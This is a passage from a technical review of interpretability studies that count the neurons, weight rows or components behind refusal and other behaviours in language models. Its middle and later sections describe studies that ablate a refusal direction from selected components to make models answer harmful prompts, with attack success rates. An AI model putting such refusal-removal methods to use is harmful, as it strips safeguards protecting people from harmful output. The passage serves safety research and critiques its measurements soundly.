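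Both studies deal with whole layers, so we don't know how strongly models compensate for a few missing neurons. Such compensation could hide the effect of removing neurons that the intact model uses. It could also affect the tests that keep only a chosen set, since later layers may help restore the behaviour. For the "an" neurons, later layers can't have done this alone, because the median divergence was still 3.15 when only the four always-on neurons remained.

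One way to detect compensation is to repeat the removal while holding later components at their original outputs. If the effect grows, those components had been compensating. Another way is to remove the suspected substitutes too, as one would have to remove both P and Q.

### Scoring a whole answer

The divergence used for "an" can be computed exactly, without sampling or interpretation, because the model gives a probability for every possible next token. Refusal, flattery or a gloomy tone only shows up over a whole answer, and there are too many possible answers to list their probabilities.

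Applying the same measure to longer texts doesn't solve the problem. The divergence between two models' probabilities for complete answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. An average of 0.05 per token, which would count as excellent preservation in the tests above, adds up to 5 over a hundred tokens. Yet the behaviour may not have changed, because a model can refuse a request in thousands of ways. Conversely, a large change at one early token can turn a refusal into an answer. Researchers therefore let the model write an answer and then classify it.

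The cheapest method looks for stock phrases. Here are some invented replies to a question about picking a lock, scored by whether they contain "I can't" or "I cannot":

| Reply | Keyword score | A careful reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Refusal | Refusal |
| "A locksmith will open it for you." | Answer | Refusal |
| "I cannot believe how easy this is. First, …" | Refusal | Answer |
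| "lock lock lock lock lock" | Answer | Neither |

Such errors would matter less if they were equally common before and after the intervention. Let r be the true share of refusals, s the share of refusals that the method recognises, and f the share of other replies that it mistakes for refusals. The measured share is then

s r + f (1 − r)

Suppose the intact model truly refuses 80% of requests, mostly in stock phrases, with s = 0.95 and f = 0. The measured share is then 76%. Now suppose that removing some neurons suppresses the stock phrases but not the refusals, so r stays at 0.8 but s falls to 0.5. The measured share drops to 40%, which makes the neurons appear to control refusal even though they control only its wording. This may be part of what happened in the Llama models that Herring and colleagues studied.

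A trained classifier can recognise refusals or harmful content without relying on fixed phrases. Chen and colleagues used one, a cost model, to score safety. It is fast and gives every answer a number, so averages are easy to compare. But it was trained on answers from normally functioning models, and it may be unreliable on the strange text a model can produce when some of its neurons are set to zero. A single number also doesn't show whether an answer became safer because the model declined, changed the subject or stopped making sense.

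A model judge is a language model that scores an answer by following written instructions. It can take the request into account and distinguish a refusal from an evasion, but its verdict depends on the instructions. Suppose that, after the neurons are removed, the model answers a harmful request with friendly but empty advice. A judge instructed to detect refusals should not count this as one, which suggests that removing the neurons disabled refusal. If the judge is instead instructed to assess whether the reply would help someone do harm, it should find that it wouldn't, which suggests that the removal made no practical difference.

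Whichever method researchers choose, they can check it by hand-labelling a sample of answers from the intact model and another from the altered model, then estimating s and f for each model. They also need enough prompts. If a model refuses 34 of 100 requests, the standard error is about 4.7 percentage points, so small differences between a selected set of neurons and a random one may be noise. Incoherent answers need their own category. With only two labels, answers from a model that can no longer write sentences have to be counted as either refusing or complying, so general damage looks like control over refusal.

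## How few neurons are enough, and how that is measured

Studies report six neurons for choosing a word after "an", about 200 for verb agreement, and 20,000 for safe answers. Both the behaviours and the ways of counting differ. Researchers may call a behaviour sparse after fixing a small share of the neurons in advance and finding that it has an effect, or after searching for the smallest set that reaches some target. They may also mean that the effect rises steeply with the first few neurons, or that a small set explains the output on many prompts.

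### A share fixed in advance

Herring and colleagues always select 0.1% of a model's neurons, which in Llama-3.1-8B is about 459 of 458,752. (Their paper lists the model with 16 layers instead of 32, which would halve the number.) They chose 0.1% because it reliably changed behaviour in models of every size they tried, so it isn't a measure of how many neurons refusal needs. Fifty neurons might have had the same effect, and 2,000 a much larger one. The model still refused 34% of the requests, so 459 neurons were too few to remove nearly all refusals.

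A fixed percentage also gives different numbers of neurons in models of different sizes. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 131,072 neurons, 0.1% is 131 neurons. If a behaviour needed the same number of neurons in a model with three and a half times as many, it would look three and a half times sparser there.

### The smallest set that reaches a target

To measure a size, one has to fix the effect and vary the number of neurons. For a given ranking and a target t, the size is

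k_t = min { k : effect of the top k neurons ≥ t }

For verb agreement, Yao and colleagues set the target t at 50% for both necessity and sufficiency, and interpolate on a logarithmic scale between neuron counts that are powers of two. If the weaker measure is 40% with 16 neurons and 60% with 32, the estimate is 2^4.5, or about 23 neurons. With a target of 60%, the estimate would be 32, so a count is hard to interpret without its target.

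The search for the minimum also considers only the top k neurons in one ranking, not every possible set, so a poor ranking can make a behaviour look much less sparse than it is. Suppose again that neurons P and Q are each enough for the preference for vowels after "an", and that a ranking puts P first and Q fortieth. A sufficiency test gives k = 1, but a necessity test gives k = 40, even though removing just P and Q would destroy the preference.

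The size of the set needed can vary even within what sounds like one behaviour. *Faithfulness to Refusal* makes models refuse more by zeroing rows of their weight matrices. Zeroing 1 to 2% of the rows was enough for requests involving hate or crime, but requests for legal advice needed 5 to 15%. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing about 10% of the rows also reduced accuracy on school mathematics to zero.

### The shape of the curve

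Two behaviours can need equally many neurons for one target and very different numbers for another. In this invented example, the figures are the share of the behaviour that remains when only the top-ranked neurons are kept:

| Neurons kept | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour R | 55% | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| Behaviour S | 2% | 15% | 90% | 99% |

The top 100 neurons preserve 90% of both behaviour R and behaviour S. A single neuron preserves more than half of R, while S needs dozens to get that far. With 1,000 neurons, S is almost complete, but R still lacks 8%, which must come from neurons further down the ranking. Plotting the effect against the number of neurons shows these differences. The plot should include a curve for random sets, since any large enough set will have an effect.

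### The share of prompts

Shilov and colleagues report coverage of about 10%, meaning that some small set of neurons is enough on about 10% of prompts. The set can differ from prompt to prompt, so the total number of neurons can still be large. Suppose a model refuses 50 kinds of request, and each kind relies on 20 neurons of its own. Refusal as a whole then involves 1,000 neurons. A study of one kind of request would find that refusal depends on very few neurons, while a study that averaged over all 50 might find it spread thinly across the model.

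### What counts as one unit

Arora and colleagues count a neuron once per token position, so their 200 units should be measured as a share of all neuron-position pairs. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, which gives about 2.3 million pairs for an opening of five tokens. The 200 units are 0.009% of those pairs, whereas dividing by the number of neurons alone would give 0.04%.

Several studies of refusal count units other than neurons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* counts rows of weight matrices in both attention and MLPs. Zeroing a row of W_gate or W_up sets one neuron to zero, but zeroing a row of W_down removes one entry of the MLP's output, to which every neuron in the layer contributes. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu and colleagues count whole attention and MLP outputs.

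Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, trained models to refuse particular kinds of harmful request while changing only selected weights. They describe each selected unit as a column of W_down, which would make it a neuron. However, they count 4,096 units per layer, which is the number of entries in the MLP's output, while a layer has 14,336 neurons. They select 20% of these entries and describe them as less than 5% of the model's parameters. Both figures can be right because each entry has 14,336 weights in W_down, so the 25,395 selected entries correspond to about 364 million weights, or 4.5% of 8 billion.

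The following table puts the reported sizes side by side:

| Study | Behaviour and model | Selected units | Out of | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herring and colleagues | Refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | About 459 neurons | 458,752 | Refusals fall from 90% to 34% | No random neurons |
| Arora and colleagues | Verb agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | About 200 neurons, counted per position | 458,752 per position | Near-perfect faithfulness and completeness | Other kinds of unit |
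| Yao and colleagues | Verb agreement, Pythia 1B | 18 neurons and one attention head | 131,072 neurons and 128 heads | Necessity 78%, sufficiency 83% | The head alone: 67% and 68% |
| Shilov and colleagues | Word after "an", Llama-3.1-8B | 6 neurons and 4 always-on neurons | 86,016 in six layers | Median divergence 0.053 when only these remain | The 4 always-on neurons alone: 3.15 |
| Chen and colleagues | Safe answers, Llama 2 | 20,000 neurons | 352,256 | Patching restores 102% of the safety gain | Random neurons, same number per layer: no visible effect |
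| Siu and colleagues | Refusal, four models | 10 to 13 attention and MLP outputs | 27 to 39 | 88 to 101% of the full steering effect | The unselected outputs |
| *Faithfulness to Refusal* | Added refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 to 10% of weight rows | All rows in attention and MLPs | The model refuses 50 to 93% of harmful prompts | Random rows, same number per layer: 0.3 to 27% |
| Kasliwal and colleagues | Added refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | 25,395 entries of MLP outputs | 126,976 | The model refuses 43 to 84% of harmful prompts | The lowest-ranked entries: 19 to 75% |

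We can't use these figures to rank the behaviours by sparsity. Yao and colleagues need fewer units for verb agreement than Arora and colleagues, but they accept a lower target, study a different model, and include an attention head that accounts for most of the effect. The six neurons for "an" influence one token, with attention and all other layers intact. In the last two rows, the researchers made a model refuse more, which may take a different number of units than making it refuse less.

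### Refusal in 10 to 13 components

Siu and colleagues take the refusal direction at the layer where removing it from the residual stream makes the model comply most often. They treat everything that writes to the stream before this layer as a component. With l earlier layers, there are 2l + 1 components, which are the token embedding and each earlier layer's attention output and MLP output.

Instead of removing the direction from the stream at one point, they remove it from the outputs of selected components before these outputs enter the stream. They want the smallest selection that works about as well. Even the smallest model has 27 components and therefore 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible selections. So they start with all components and eliminate them one at a time, in two stages:

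1. **By projection.** On harmful prompts, they measure how much the intervention reduces the stream's component along the refusal direction. At each step they drop whichever attention or MLP output contributes least to the reduction, as long as at least 95% of the full reduction remains.
2. **By behaviour.** They let the model answer harmful prompts, and a second model judges whether the answers are harmful. The share of harmful answers is the attack success rate. They drop the component whose loss lowers this rate least, and stop when any further loss would lower it by more than five percentage points.

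They then tested the selections on 512 new prompts:

| Model | Components selected | Effect compared with removal at one point | Effect compared with removal from all components | Attack success rate when using only the unselected components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 27 (48%) | 88.3% | 94% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 90.9% | 90% | 34.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 11 of 29 (38%) | 96.5% | 96% | 3.3% |
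| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 10 of 35 (29%) | 100.5% | 92% | 17.8% |

The headline range of 88 to 101% uses removal at one point as the baseline. With removal from all components as the baseline, which is closer to what the elimination is meant to preserve, the range is 90 to 96%.

The last column reports the complement control. Removing the direction from the selected components is a removal test, and the model largely stops refusing. Removing it from all the other components is close to a retention test, because only the selected ones can still write it. Gemma and Phi then refuse almost as often as usual. Mistral's 17.8% and Qwen's 34.6% have to be compared with how often these models answer harmful requests anyway. Removing random directions led to about 11% of the full steering effect in both models, so probably only a small part of Mistral's figure comes from the intervention, but most of Qwen's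 does.

In Qwen, removing the refusal direction from either group of components weakens refusal, which suggests that the two groups' contributions add up. If the groups could replace each other, removing the direction from either one would leave refusal intact. Siu and colleagues instead conclude that Qwen and Mistral encode refusal more redundantly. Across the four models, the selected components supply only 50 to 63% of the refusal direction. Removing about half of the direction is apparently enough to make a model comply, even though many other components contribute to it.

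The number of components kept depends on the stopping rules. Stricter and looser thresholds left between 7 and 15 components, or 20 to 56% of the total. Because the elimination never restores a component it has dropped, it may have missed a smaller selection.

### Half of the dimensions

Siu and colleagues also tested how many entries of the refusal direction the intervention needs. They kept only the largest entries that together made up 95% of the direction's squared length, which took 51 to 54% of the dimensions. When applied to the selected components, this reduced direction retained 86 to 99% of the full steering effect. They infer that refusal is aligned with the residual stream's coordinate axes and concentrated in a sparse subset of them.

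But a random direction would need almost as few. Its entries follow a bell curve, and we can calculate how many of the largest ones make up 95% of the squared length. With f for the standard normal density, we need the cutoff c for which

∫_{|z|>c} z² f(z) dz = 0.95

This gives c ≈ 0.59, and about 55% of the entries are larger than that in absolute value. So the refusal direction needs 51 to 54% of the dimensions, compared with 55% for a random direction. Siu and colleagues describe the refusal direction's entries as roughly normally distributed, apart from one to eight outliers per model.

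Their two controls don't change this. The first used the remaining half of the dimensions, and the effect fell to between 1% and 14% of the original. Those dimensions account for only 5% of the squared length, so using them alone would have little effect for any direction. The second rotated the refusal direction at random and kept the same number of its largest entries, but didn't rotate the activations. The effect fell to between 0.6% and 11.2%. A randomly rotated direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the original, so removing it should hardly affect refusal even with every entry in place. Testing whether the axes matter would require rotating the activations too and checking whether the intervention then needs more entries. The calculation for random directions suggests it would need only slightly more.

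"Sparse" is therefore a poor description of the dimensions and fits the components only loosely. A third to a half of the components is a moderate concentration, and each component is large. Eight MLPs of the size used in Llama-3.1-8B contain 114,688 neurons. The study narrows down which layers write the refusal direction but doesn't test whether a few neurons within them would be enough.

The selection does seem to have a practical benefit. In Phi-4-Mini, removing the direction from all components lowered accuracy on MMLU by 22.4 percentage points and on school mathematics by 28.1. When it was removed from only the selected components and dimensions, the losses were 2.0 and 1.4 points. In the other three models, both versions did little damage.

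### How much two random sets overlap

If a behaviour depended on one small set of neurons, different methods should find roughly the same set. The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard overlap J, the size of the two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. Cavus and colleagues used it for hallucination neurons.

Some overlap will occur by chance. Suppose each set is a random share p of N units. A unit is in both sets with probability p², so the expected size of the intersection is p²N. The two sets have 2pN members between them, and subtracting the ones that we counted twice leaves a union of (2p − p²)N. The overlap is therefore about

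J ≈ p²N / (2p − p²)N = p / (2 − p)

For p = 1% this is 0.005, and for p = 20% it is 0.111. An overlap of 0.1 would therefore be far above chance at p = 1%, but about what chance would produce at p = 20%.

The Jaccard overlap is also easy to misread, because the union grows as the sets drift apart. For sets of equal size, the share of each set that also belongs to the other is

s = 2J / (1 + J)

and by chance this share is simply p. The two results that researchers cite most directly for and against a shared set of refusal units look like this:

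| Comparison | Share selected | J by chance | J observed | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attribution methods, same kind of harm | 1% | 0.005 | 0.03 to 0.06 | 6 to 11% |
| Two kinds of harm, same attribution method | 20% | 0.111 | 0.571 on average | 73% |

The first comparison, from *Faithfulness to Refusal*, is between integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a model's output back through its layers. The paper describes an overlap of 3 to 6% as 3 to 6 shared rows out of every 100, but that overlap corresponds to 6 to 11. Their overlap is 6 to 12 times what chance would predict, yet the two methods still select mostly different rows, and both selections make the models refuse more.

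Some of this disagreement may be only apparent. About 78% of the rows that relevance propagation selected in Llama-3.1-8B are in W_gate or W_up. Each neuron has one row in each matrix, and because Swish(0) = 0, zeroing either row sets the neuron to zero. If one method selects a neuron's W_gate row and the other selects its W_up row, the rows count as a mismatch even though zeroing either one has the same effect. Counting neurons instead of rows would show how often this happens.

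### The overlap between kinds of harm

Kasliwal and colleagues selected MLP output entries in Llama-3.1-8B separately for crime, hate, health, legal and sexual requests. The overlap between any two selections ranged from 0.540 to 0.609, and they conclude that the model uses largely the same subnetwork to refuse all five kinds of request.

The selected entries are concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and layer 31, so the chance level of 0.111, which is calculated for an even spread over the layers, is too low. If 70% of each selection lay at random positions within these seven layers and the rest were spread over the other 24, the expected overlap would be about 0.30. If each selection lay entirely within the seven layers, it would be 0.80, more than the observed value. Kasliwal and colleagues don't report a chance level that accounts for this concentration, so we can't tell how much of the agreement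 comes from selecting the same entries rather than just the same layers.

The method may also create some of the overlap. It scores entries by appending a stock refusal to a harmful request in one run and a stock agreement in the other, using the same collection of phrases for every kind of harm. Entries that respond to the phrases will score highly for all five kinds, whether or not the model uses those entries to decide whether to refuse.

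*Faithfulness to Refusal* used relevance propagation on Qwen3-8B and found more separation between kinds of harm. The overlap was 0.445 between hate and crime and 0.287 between medical and legal requests, but at most 0.13 across these two pairs. Even if each set contained 10% of the rows, the overlap expected by chance would be only 0.05. So the kinds of harm share some rows, but whether they share most of them seems to depend on the model, the unit or the method.

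### "The refusal neurons"

When largely different sets of neurons all change refusal, it is more accurate to call each one "a set that is enough to change refusal in a given model with a given intervention" than "the refusal neurons", which suggests a single list that every good method would find. *Faithfulness to Refusal* claims that its rows are sufficient and specific, but not that they are necessary or unique.

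Even so, its conclusion that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace" goes further than the experiment supports. The edits zero rows that push the model towards complying with harmful requests, and zeroing either of two different sets can weaken compliance enough to make the model refuse. This shows that there are several ways to make a model refuse more, but not that the unmodified model computes refusal in several places.

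Kasliwal and colleagues give a clearer example of different sets with similar effects. As a control, they trained the lowest-scoring entries instead of the highest-scoring ones, so the two sets did not overlap. Gemma-3-4B then refused 87.0% of hateful requests, compared with 91.0% after training the highest-scoring entries and 64.6% before training. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the highest-scoring entries did better by 20 percentage points on average. The scores therefore carry some information, but training can also produce refusal by changing the entries that the method ranks as least relevant to it.

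Repeated searches with one method can also select different components. Siu and colleagues often had several components that they could drop with almost the same loss, so they repeated the second stage, choosing among them at random. In Phi-4-Mini, the selections had an average overlap of 0.66, compared with about 0.24 expected by chance. Eight components appeared in every selection and nine in only some, yet the attack success rate stayed between 90% and 92%. There is more reason to count the eight as part of "the" mechanism than the nine, although all the searches began from the same reduced list of candidates, which makes agreement more likely.

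Kazemi and colleagues report that changing a single neuron was enough to alter refusal in seven models. But a small set of neurons can change a behaviour even when many more take part in it. For example, if 20 non-overlapping sets of 459 neurons could each reduce refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, each set would contain 0.1% of the model's neurons, but together they would contain 2%. Researchers could count such sets by repeating the search, each time excluding the neurons already found, until a new set has no more effect than a random one.
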